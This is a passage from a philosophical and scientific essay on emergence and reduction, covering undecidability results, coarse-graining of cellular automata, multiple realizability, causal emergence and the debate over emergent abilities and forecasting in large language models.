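Gu and colleagues concluded that any large-scale law about these properties must be logically independent of the interactions between spins. Their theorem is just as much a problem for higher-level science, even though this conclusion seems to favor it. A higher-level law that let physicists calculate the magnetization of any of these grids from a description of the grid would give them an algorithm for doing so, and the theorem shows that no such algorithm exists. Physicists would have to measure the grids one at a time. Gu and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose accepting some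 values as axioms on the basis of experiments or finite simulations.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result about quantum systems. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a system's ground state and its next-lowest state, and it determines much of what a material does at low temperatures. A system on a square lattice with L particles on each side is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive value however large L becomes. In a gapless system, the possible energies form a continuum directly above the lowest.

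For each whole number n, the three mathematicians described a set of interactions between neighboring particles. The system is gapped if a certain universal computer halts on the input n, and gapless if it runs forever. The strength of one interaction encodes the digits of n, and the ground state encodes the history of the computation. The ground state also contains a non-repeating pattern of ever larger squares, each holding a copy of the computer with only as much memory as fits inside. Every copy that halts adds a little energy. If the computer halts on n, all sufficiently large squares add energy, so the total grows without limit as the lattice grows. This pushes a continuum of states away from the lowest state and leaves a gap. An algorithm that could distinguish gapped from gapless systems would therefore solve the halting problem.

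Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial. Each particle can be in a vast number of states, and nobody knows whether the result still holds if the interactions change slightly. Their method also cannot show that any of the famous open questions about spectral gaps is undecidable. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) later extended the result from lattices to chains of particles.

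*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) proves that an algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge on the true gap of an infinite system. No general algorithm can compute lower bounds that converge, or determine how close the upper bounds are to the true value. So although a computer could eventually confirm that a gap is smaller than 1, no method can confirm in every case that a gap is larger than zero.

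### From infinite systems to finite ones

Every real magnet is finite, and no finite Ising grid is undecidable, because one could find its ground state by listing every arrangement of the spins and comparing their energies. A grid of 100 by 100 spins has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, a number with 3,011 digits, so nobody will ever do it this way. But this obstacle is only practical, of the kind Anderson described.

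Gu and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that even with a supercomputer that could simulate complex systems, we would not understand them without concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. This may be true, but it changes the subject from what people can derive to what they can understand.

The spectral gap result is more relevant to finite systems. As one of these lattices grows, it looks increasingly gapless until, at some threshold size, a gap of 1 suddenly appears. The threshold can be arbitrarily large, and no general algorithm can compute it from the interactions. One could still calculate the gap at any single size, given enough time. But physicists usually study small samples and extrapolate, and no method of extrapolation works in general for these lattices. Nobody knows whether any natural material behaves like this.

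In ordinary phase transitions, by contrast, a large finite system behaves almost like an infinite one. As the physicist Leo Kadanoff notes in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), the magnetization of a large finite magnet changes very steeply where an infinite magnet's would jump. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Less is Different* (2011) that there is "no mystery" here, because adding atoms makes the range over which the two curves differ as narrow as one likes. The infinite magnet is then a convenient approximation to a large finite one, whose behavior follows from its parts. If Butterfield is right, the infinite limit does not make phase transitions underivable in principle.

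### Simple laws for complicated automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) showed in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that a computationally irreducible system can still have a simple theory, because scientists rarely want to predict every detail. They tested the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next color to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

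They coarse-grained these automata by grouping neighboring cells into blocks and giving each block a single color. The aim was to find a new rule for the blocks that would agree exactly with the old rule for the cells. In symbols, the condition is

P(f^T(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a,

where f is the rule for cells, g is the rule for blocks, P turns cells into blocks, and T is the number of cell steps per block step. Running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring first and running the simple system.

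In rule 146, for example, a cell turns black if all three cells in its neighborhood are black, or if one neighbor is black and the other two cells are white. Otherwise it turns white. The patterns this produces look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three were black. They found that at every third step the blocks obey rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbors were black. Large black regions therefore shrink from both ends at a steady rate.

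Working backwards shows why. Under rule 146, a run of three black cells can come only from a run of five one step earlier. The five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine, which is exactly three blocks. The law for blocks holds even though the details it ignores can have large effects on individual cells. Replacing one white block in the starting row with a different arrangement that also counts as white can make the cells differ more and more from the original history, while the blocks behave exactly as before.

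Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 automata, including some of the most complicated. They don't know whether the other 16 are impossible to coarse-grain in principle or whether their search was too small. They had no general method for finding a good coarse-graining, so they tried different block sizes and colorings until something worked.

One weakness of the finding is that nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only one of the 256 rules then known to be irreducible was rule 110, which is universal, and the simple law the paper gives for it is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if one colors a block of five cells black only when it contains that sequence, every block is white after the first step. The paper also describes an automaton whose cells have two independent components, one following rule 110 and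 the other following rule 128. Ignoring the rule 110 component gives a simple, nontrivial law for an irreducible system. This shows that such systems exist, but this one was designed to have a simple law.

Whether anyone can derive a system's detailed behavior from its parts is therefore a separate question from whether the system has a usable higher-level law. Rule 146 has such a law, although nobody knows a shortcut for predicting its individual cells. The law itself can be derived from below, since a computer can confirm it by checking all 512 possible rows of nine cells. The frequency of gliders in the Game of Life also follows a law, but people have to measure it. Other systems may be hard to predict in detail and have no simple law at any level. For a related reason, Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes amending Bedau's definition to require that an emergent large-scale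 state be not only underivable but also compressible, meaning that some description of it is much shorter than a full list of its details.

To establish that an AI model's behavior has stable regularities, researchers have to find them. Evidence that nobody can predict the behavior from the model's parts is not evidence that such regularities exist.

### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, objects to offering "emergence" as an explanation. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. He argues that everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so the label applies to all of it. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can therefore make no new predictions about it. He accepts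 the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as in "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics". As a test, he suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether its meaning changes.

The online discussion *Is Emergence Magic?* collects several of the replies readers have made since. One is that calling something emergent rules out certain explanations, even if it doesn't supply one. For example, calling the order in an ant colony emergent means denying that any ant is in charge, so someone who accepts this will stop looking for an ant that gives the orders.

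Another reply questions whether the label "emergent" fits everything. When a reader suggested superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence, Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity is emergent too, and that this was the problem. A second reader disagreed, because a lump of ordinary material is made of smaller lumps that don't superconduct either, so nothing new appears in the whole.

Critics also say that Yudkowsky attacked careless uses of the word "emergence" instead of the best philosophical ones. A defender searched the web for "the power of emergence" and soon found an interview in which Steven Johnson, the author of a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical". This shows that people did use the word in the way Yudkowsky criticized, but his criticism doesn't apply to Bedau, whose definition makes a claim that could turn out to be false. A quick way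 to predict the R pentomino, for example, would refute what Bedau said about it. Still, calling a system weakly emergent tells us little, because Bedau himself considers weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception" and says the hard part is to find the interesting cases.

Anderson's essay passes Yudkowsky's test where it relies on broken symmetry, which is a specific mechanism. It offers no such mechanism for psychology or the social sciences, so it is fair to ask what anyone can now predict in those fields that they could not predict before.

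## When is a higher-level description an explanation in its own right?

Several philosophers have argued that a higher-level description can explain an event better than the details do, even for someone who knows the position of every particle. If they are right, such descriptions are not always just shortcuts for people who can't work with the details.

### The square peg

In 1975, Hilary Putnam used the example of a wooden board and a peg to argue that a higher-level description can be an explanation in its own right. The board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg that measures 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. In principle, a physicist could also explain this by describing every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam called that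 a "terrible" explanation, if it was one at all, because it buries the reason under irrelevant facts. The explanation from shape applies to pegs of any hard material, and it would still hold if the atoms were arranged a little differently.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that explaining too much is different from failing to explain. Describing the particles gives more detail than Putnam wanted, but it still explains why the peg fits, whereas saying that the peg fits because it is green would be a mistake because the color has no effect. Sober considers the choice between broad and detailed explanations a matter of taste. "Smoking causes cancer" is more general than any statement about the chemicals in smoke, but cancer researchers have good reasons to ask which chemicals do the damage.

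Sober also discusses probabilities, and this part of his paper suggests that more than taste is involved. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A or B. Then

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A) × Pr(A | smoking) + Pr(cancer | B) × Pr(B | smoking).

Suppose A gives cancer to 20% of the smokers who inhale it, B gives cancer to 10%, and half of all smokers inhale A while the other half inhale B. The risk from smoking is then 15%. If manufacturers switched every brand to B, the risk would fall to 10%, and someone who knew only how much people smoked could not explain the drop. This cannot happen with the peg, because every arrangement of atoms that makes a hard cube of that size gives the same result.

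### Money, jade and pain

Philosophers call a property multiply realizable if different kinds of lower-level state can each give something that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer, and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used this idea to argue that a science can resist reduction to physics even if every event it describes is physical. Reduction, as he defined it, requires "bridge laws", which match each term of the higher science to a term in the laws of physics. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a check. A physical definition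 of "monetary exchange" would have to be a "wildly disjunctive" list, and no law of physics is about everything on that list.

Anderson's argument was about what people can work out, while Fodor's would apply even to someone with unlimited knowledge of particles. Fodor thought psychology exists because some important generalizations are about things that have nothing interesting in common physically, not just because neurons are small and hard to observe. He accepted that such generalizations have exceptions. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money separately, but they would then have no general laws.

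Sober sees no reason why a long list should prevent an explanation. If every item on the list leads, by some physical law, to a result that counts as bad money driving out good, then Gresham's law follows. Fodor might not have objected much. He thought the main point of reduction was to find the physical mechanisms through which events conform to higher-level laws, and he doubted only that physics would supply the right categories for stating those laws.

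Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, thought that Fodor's premise damaged psychology instead of protecting it. He compared pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists confirmed "jade is green" on millions of samples and then discovered that all of them were jadeite, they would have strong evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. With a scientific law, evidence from some samples should carry over to the next, but evidence about some pieces of jade doesn't automatically do so. If pain is one physical state in humans and a very different one in Martians, then evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious tells us little about Martians. Kim concluded that there would be a separate psychology for each type of physical structure and no science of pain in general.

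Anyone who uses a word like "deception" for both people and language models faces Kim's objection. Findings about deceptive people might not carry over to a network with a very different internal organization, and findings about one network might not carry over to another.

The objection shows that different realizations can fail to behave alike, but not that they always do. Kim noted that "emerald" covers both African and non-African emeralds, which is no problem because they are alike in the relevant ways. Very mixed collections can also behave alike. In rule 146, the cellular automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained, the seven arrangements of three cells that count as a "white" block share only that at least one cell is white, yet the blocks follow a simple law exactly. Researchers therefore have to check, for each law, whether the different realizations behave alike.

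### The exclusion argument

Kim's more famous objection is that higher-level states cause nothing. On this view, when someone has a headache and reaches for an aspirin, the headache doesn't cause the reaching.

1. The headache depends on the state of the brain, so it cannot change unless the brain does.
2. The headache is not identical to that brain state, because other physical states could also realize it.
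3. The brain state, together with the physical surroundings, is already sufficient to make the arm move.
4. An event does not normally have two separate sufficient causes. Two marksmen may occasionally hit the same target at the same moment, but it would be absurd to think that every human action involves a coincidence like this.
5. The headache therefore has no causal work left to do.

These steps apply to any system with higher and lower levels, not only to minds. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) points out that all causal power would seem to "drain away" to the lowest level of any system. If the argument rules out a language model's persona as a cause, it equally rules out the features and circuits that interpretability researchers find.

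Step 4 looks mistaken under interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward has developed. Interventionism says that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that changes X and affects Y only through X. If curing the headache would stop the person from reaching for the aspirin, the headache is a cause. The brain state is a cause too, because changing it could also stop the arm. Both claims are about what would happen if something were different, so they don't compete.

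Critics reply that interventions on the mind are "fat-handed", meaning that they change more than one thing at once. No one can cure a headache without changing the brain, so we can't tell whether the effects of the cure came from the change in the headache or the change in the brain. Defenders of interventionism answer that these are not two separate changes, because the change in the headache consists of the change in the brain. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, considers this debate unresolved. He also doubts that interventionism could ever show that higher levels have causal powers of their own, as opposed to giving us good causal explanations. A good causal explanation is enough for a researcher who wants to know what to change to alter a behavior.

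Interventionism allows causes at many levels but gives no rule for choosing which one to cite. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning as specific as the effect requires and no more. In his example, which *Proportionality* (2021) retells, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thought it better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Saying that she pecked because the target had a color would be too vague, since she would have ignored a blue one. By the same standard, a headache explains why someone wanted an aspirin better than the exact state of every neuron does, because the person would still have wanted one if a few neurons had fired differently.

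One weakness of the proportionality principle is that it does not rule out a table listing every possible shade and whether Sophie pecks at it. The table would contain everything that "she pecks at red" tells us, and nothing in it would be misleading. Woodward came to think that proportionality allows broad categories but does not require them. For a brain, though, such a table would be impossibly long, and nobody has one.

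### Screening off

The idea of screening off makes these disputes more precise. A higher-level variable screens off lower-level detail when, once it is known, the detail adds nothing to the prediction. In symbols, if E is the effect, H the higher-level state, and L any lower-level state that realizes H, then

Pr(E | H, L) = Pr(E | H).

The peg's size, shape and hardness screen off the arrangement of its atoms, but smoking does not screen off the choice between carcinogens A and B. Screening off also depends on which effect we are asking about. For example, the peg's size and shape don't screen off its material if we ask whether it will float.

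The exclusion argument is appealing largely because lower-level states can screen off higher-level ones. Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, describes the worry that neural states screen off mental causes. In one sense they do, because a complete description of the brain already settles whether the person has a headache, so adding that they have one cannot improve anyone's predictions. But a complete physical description screens off *every* higher-level property in this way, including useless ones that appear in no science, such as Fodor's example of being transported to a point less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower. Because this kind of screening off is guaranteed, it doesn't help us decide which higher-level properties are worth studying. A higher-level state screens off the details below it much less often, and this is very useful when it happens.

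### Why details drop out

When Fodor later defended his view against Kim, he asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009) used the question as a paper's title. It is a good question because it would be surprising if very different arrangements of matter followed the same law for no reason.

Physicists have an answer for one group of cases, which they call universality. If a liquid and its vapor are heated together in a sealed container, their densities converge until they become equal at a critical temperature *T*c. Close to that temperature, the difference in density is proportional to (*T*c − *T*)^β, where β is about 0.33. The exponent is the same for water and carbon dioxide, and even for the magnetization of certain magnets. In the 1970s, physicists worked out why by replacing small groups of particles with blocks, calculating how the blocks affect one another,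 and repeatedly grouping them into larger blocks. Most differences between materials shrink with each step, and only a few facts, such as the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the system, determine the exponent. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that multiple realization in other sciences calls for the same kind of explanation.

Universality is excellent evidence that an explanation can leave out microscopic details, but it doesn't extend to every property. Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponent, but their critical temperatures are about 374°C and 31°C. Physicists also needed a theory of interacting particles to explain why the details don't matter to the exponent, so Weinberg's arrows of explanation still point downward. Psychologists have no comparable calculation for working out which details of a brain they can ignore.

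More often, a higher-level description screens off the details only roughly. Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) is about such cases. On his view, a pattern is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing it piece by piece. One of his examples is a picture of black and white stripes with some dots in the wrong color.

Suppose the picture has 900 dots, so a full list takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the best possible code needs about 73 bits on average to record the errors, plus a few bits to describe the stripes. If 25% are wrong, an exact record takes about 730 bits, which is not much shorter than the full list. It may then be better to say only "stripes", which takes a few bits and is wrong about a quarter of the dots. How much error to accept depends on what the description is for. Dennett thought that two people could reasonably choose different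 patterns in the same data, with different balances of brevity and error. He also imagined a Game of Life grid big enough to run a chess program. Someone who treated the program as a player looking for good moves could predict it with far less work than someone who updated every cell, but would sometimes be wrong.

Short descriptions of old data are easy to find by luck, so brevity alone is a weak test of whether a pattern is real. According to Dewhurst, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore added the condition that a real pattern must be projectible, meaning it supports predictions about new cases.

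### Can a coarser description carry more information?

Dennett's trade assumes that a coarser description gives something up. Hoel's theory of causal emergence, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) introduced in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, implies that it can sometimes gain. They measured this with a quantity called effective information (EI). To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and asks how much the choice of state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

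EI = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the example of a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves, and state 4 stays where it is.

```
             Next state
Chosen     1     2     3     4
  1       1/3   1/3   1/3    0
  2       1/3   1/3   1/3    0
  3       1/3   1/3   1/3    0
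  4        0     0     0     1
```

If someone chooses each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Choosing state 4 removes all of it, while choosing any other state leaves three equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and renaming state 4 B gives a system in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If someone chooses A half the time and B half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty at the start and none left over, so EI is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarser description is more informative. Hoel compares it to an error-correcting code, which uses fewer distinct signals so that each one arrives reliably. Coarse-graining can also raise EI in a system without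 randomness. In another example, a network of six deterministic logic gates has an EI of 2.43 bits, which rises to 3 bits after coarse-graining because many of the detailed states lead to the same outcome.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objects that the gain comes from changing how often one chooses each state. Choosing each of the four states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, but the calculation for the merged system puts it there only half the time. If we use ¾ and ¼ for the merged system, its EI is 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed system's. And if we choose states 1, 2 and 3 one sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time, the detailed system also reaches 1 bit. Aaronson points out that when the two distributions match, the exact state is always at least as informative as the coarse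 one, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the coarse one.

Hoel had already considered a similar objection in his 2016 paper, where he suggested that some systems may naturally enter their higher-level states about equally often. That may be true of some systems, but someone would have to show it for each one. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) similarly warns that a badly chosen intervention may reveal more about the probe than about the system.

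In his 2025 paper, Hoel lists the dependence on a uniform distribution as one of the problems with the original theory. His revised measure in effect divides the information by the maximum that a system with that number of states could carry. With matching distributions, the four-state system scores 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 and the merged system scores 0.81/1 = 0.81. The merged system still scores higher, but only because it uses its states more efficiently, since both descriptions carry the same amount of information.

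Aaronson's objection succeeds against the claim that the coarser description contains more information. But the two descriptions tie at 0.81 bits, because merging the three states into A loses nothing. Once we know the system was in A, knowing which of the three states it was in doesn't improve our predictions.

### What a good higher-level description needs

A higher-level description can be an explanation in its own right if, given that description, the lower-level details make little or no further difference to the effect being explained. People who propose such an explanation should therefore specify the effect, the conditions under which the explanation holds, and how much error they accept.

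A higher-level description should also hold up under intervention, meaning that different ways of putting a system into the same higher-level state should have the same effect. Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease, because raising LDL cholesterol increases the risk and raising HDL cholesterol does not. Causal abstraction, a method for testing descriptions of neural networks, makes this requirement exact.

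The description must also distinguish between outcomes that matter. Hoel notes that a coarse description can be consistent with the detailed one and still make no causal contribution of its own. In the extreme case, a description that merges all of a system's states into one would never be wrong, but it would predict only that the system will be in that state.

Finally, the description has to work in cases that weren't used to find it. If its users want to apply it to systems built differently, it has to work in those too. Most higher-level laws will fail somewhere, as Fodor expected, and he thought lower-level sciences would explain the exceptions. So where an exception would do serious harm, people have a reason to study the parts even when the higher-level law is good.

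## Does Anderson's argument apply to language models?

Anderson doubted that anyone could start from the laws of physics and reconstruct the universe. The developers of a language model are much better placed to reconstruct its behavior, because they have every weight and can run the model to find out how it would answer a prompt.

### What running a model can and cannot tell

As Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, apart from the random choice of tokens and small differences in how hardware rounds decimals. Someone who recorded these could reproduce any answer exactly. A model's input-output behavior therefore gives no reason to believe in strong emergence.

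Havlík nevertheless argues that these models have "genuine emergent properties" that do not reduce to the behavior of single neurons. One of his examples is a network's ability to recognize cats, which depends on many weights at once and in general cannot be translated into a list of rules. This is good evidence that the ability is hard to trace, but it fits weak emergence just as well, because the network's response to any picture of a cat can still be calculated from its weights.

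Running a model does not reveal everything it would do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and safety researchers would like to know whether any of them leads to a dangerous answer. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) says that the developers of a finished model may be unaware of most of its capabilities, because some appear only when somebody types the right input. It gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

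People can predict some of a model's answers without doing its arithmetic. For example, almost anyone would guess that a current model will say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. That guess comes from knowing what developers train models to do and how models have answered before, not from examining the weights.

Physicists usually can't run the simulation itself. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So physicists can often say only that a large molecule's behavior follows from quantum mechanics in principle. For a language model, a computer can derive any single answer in seconds or minutes. But people lack a short way to know the model's behavior over all inputs, comparable to the simple rule that gives a glider's position in the Game of Life after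 a million steps.

### "More is different" as a claim about size

The phrase "more is different" entered AI research through an argument about larger models. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (January 2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used Anderson's essay to argue that AI systems would change in kind as they grew. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase, whether sudden or gradual. For example, a chain reaction starts suddenly once there is enough densely packed uranium, while people took up specialized trades gradually as populations grew.

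In his series *More Is Different for AI*, he warned that future systems might fail in ways that no existing system does, and that these failures might appear too quickly for a wait-and-see approach to work. But he also argued that "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far", so good experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones.

A month later, Ganguli and colleagues described a similar mix of predictability and surprise. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation, so they can use the trend to plan investments. Specific skills can improve much less predictably. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model. Ganguli and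 colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They credited the idea to Steinhardt and Anderson. In one of their examples, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance. Factors other than size also mattered, since a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded on 14 tasks at which larger models had failed.

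Anderson also wrote about extrapolating from a few particles to many, so the comparison is fair. But predicting a large model from small ones is different from predicting a model's behavior from its weights. Someone could do the first perfectly without knowing how to do the second.

### Did the scoring create the jumps?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

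accuracy = p^L.

For a five-token answer, raising the chance p of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 0.5. The same improvement therefore looks like a surge when only perfect answers count, but steady when the score is the number of wrong tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same outputs by counting the tokens that needed correcting, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the abilities labeled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. They did not deny that some abilities might really appear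 suddenly.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, it has made only one mistake by this count but is wrong by 7,000. That is a good reason not to measure skill by this count, but the count can still be useful for forecasting, since a smooth measure may show that a model is approaching an ability it does not yet have.

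Later experiments suggest that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two large multiple-choice tests over the course of training. Performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain threshold, even under two continuous scores.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck also matters. They trained hundreds of small networks to add, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that mostly failed. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually as the networks got larger, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could easily see a sudden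 jump. The two groups still appeared when performance was measured with a continuous score. Retraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. The retrained versions also split into two groups on a multiple-choice test.

On these tasks, there is a real difference between a network that has an ability and one that lacks it, but the probability that a network acquires the ability changes smoothly with size. This may also explain why Sun and Wang, as Berti and colleagues report, found no sharp transition on any of twelve common tests across thousands of public models. Averaging over so many models may hide the jumps in individual ones.

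### Forecasting abilities in 2025 and 2026

Whether an ability can be predicted matters more to Anderson's argument than whether it appears suddenly. Until recently, such predictions had a poor record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from the loss of smaller models, and found that the expected linear trend fit closely in only 39% of cases. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable jumps in ability are, and that it was not yet clear whether new methods would help.

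One such method appeared in November 2026. Small models often score zero on a hard test, which leaves forecasters with no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, solved this by giving the models help, for instance by showing them part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their law is

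accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c),

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They estimated a, b and c from small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do alone.

In one test, the forecast used only models trained with at most a thousandth of the large model's computation. The large model solved 25.9% of a set of grade-school math problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that result. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

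This is strong evidence that people can predict at least some of the jumps. But van Adrichem and colleagues worked from the scores of other models and derived nothing from the large model's weights, so their result does not vindicate constructionism. The method also requires a test with worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the help. It can therefore forecast how well a future model will do on a known task, but it cannot predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

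### Emergence without jumps

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that sudden improvement is not what complexity scientists mean by emergence. They call a system emergent if it has coarse-grained variables that predict its behavior, and if knowing the lower-level details adds nothing to that prediction. In a language model, those details are the weights and activations. In their standard example, a molecular simulation of a fluid has to track every particle's position and momentum, while fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. Fluid dynamics doesn't require any sudden change to work. Conversely, an unfinished program may suddenly start working when a programmer adds the last piece of code, but this doesn't make its new ability emergent.

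They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

- Adding more parts produces a new organization that has a short description.
- The system changes phase, as water does when it freezes, and the new phase can be described in a new way.
- The system itself uses compressed representations to work better or more cheaply.
- It discovers a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities.
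- What it acquires on some tasks lets it succeed at different ones.

Sudden jumps in test scores are poor evidence for the second condition. Physicists usually cause a phase transition by changing one simple quantity, such as temperature. But the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent weights with a huge body of text. It also isn't clear that the model's abilities have distinct phases.

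Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, large numbers of simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do this. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complicated environment. Training a language model, for example, adjusts each of its weights individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing.

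Krakauer and colleagues conclude that impressive behavior is weaker evidence of emergence in a knowledge-in system, because the complexity may have come in with the data. In the extreme case, a network would have separate machinery for every regularity in its training text, and no shorter description of it would exist. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network for a shorter description. One candidate is the representation of the board that researchers found inside OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. This representation is a much shorter summary of a game than the list of moves. However, another team argued that it was really a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that it caused the model's predictions.

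Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and turn it into three questions: whether a simple internal mechanism accompanies the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behavior, and whether, once the mechanism is known, the weights add nothing to predictions of the behavior. They report that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list this way.

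Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, have since answered the first two questions for a few simple skills. They studied snapshots of small language models saved throughout training. One skill, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, appeared abruptly, at a different time for each random seed and generally earlier in larger models. At the same moment, some attention heads, which move information between tokens, stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to focus on the previous token or on the token to copy. The researchers then imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first snapshot that had a skill on the snapshot before it. For the skills they tested this way, the earlier snapshot gained most of the missing ability.

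This shows that the attention patterns were what the earlier snapshot lacked, but not that they screen off the weights, since the rest of the network stayed in place and still contributed to the output.

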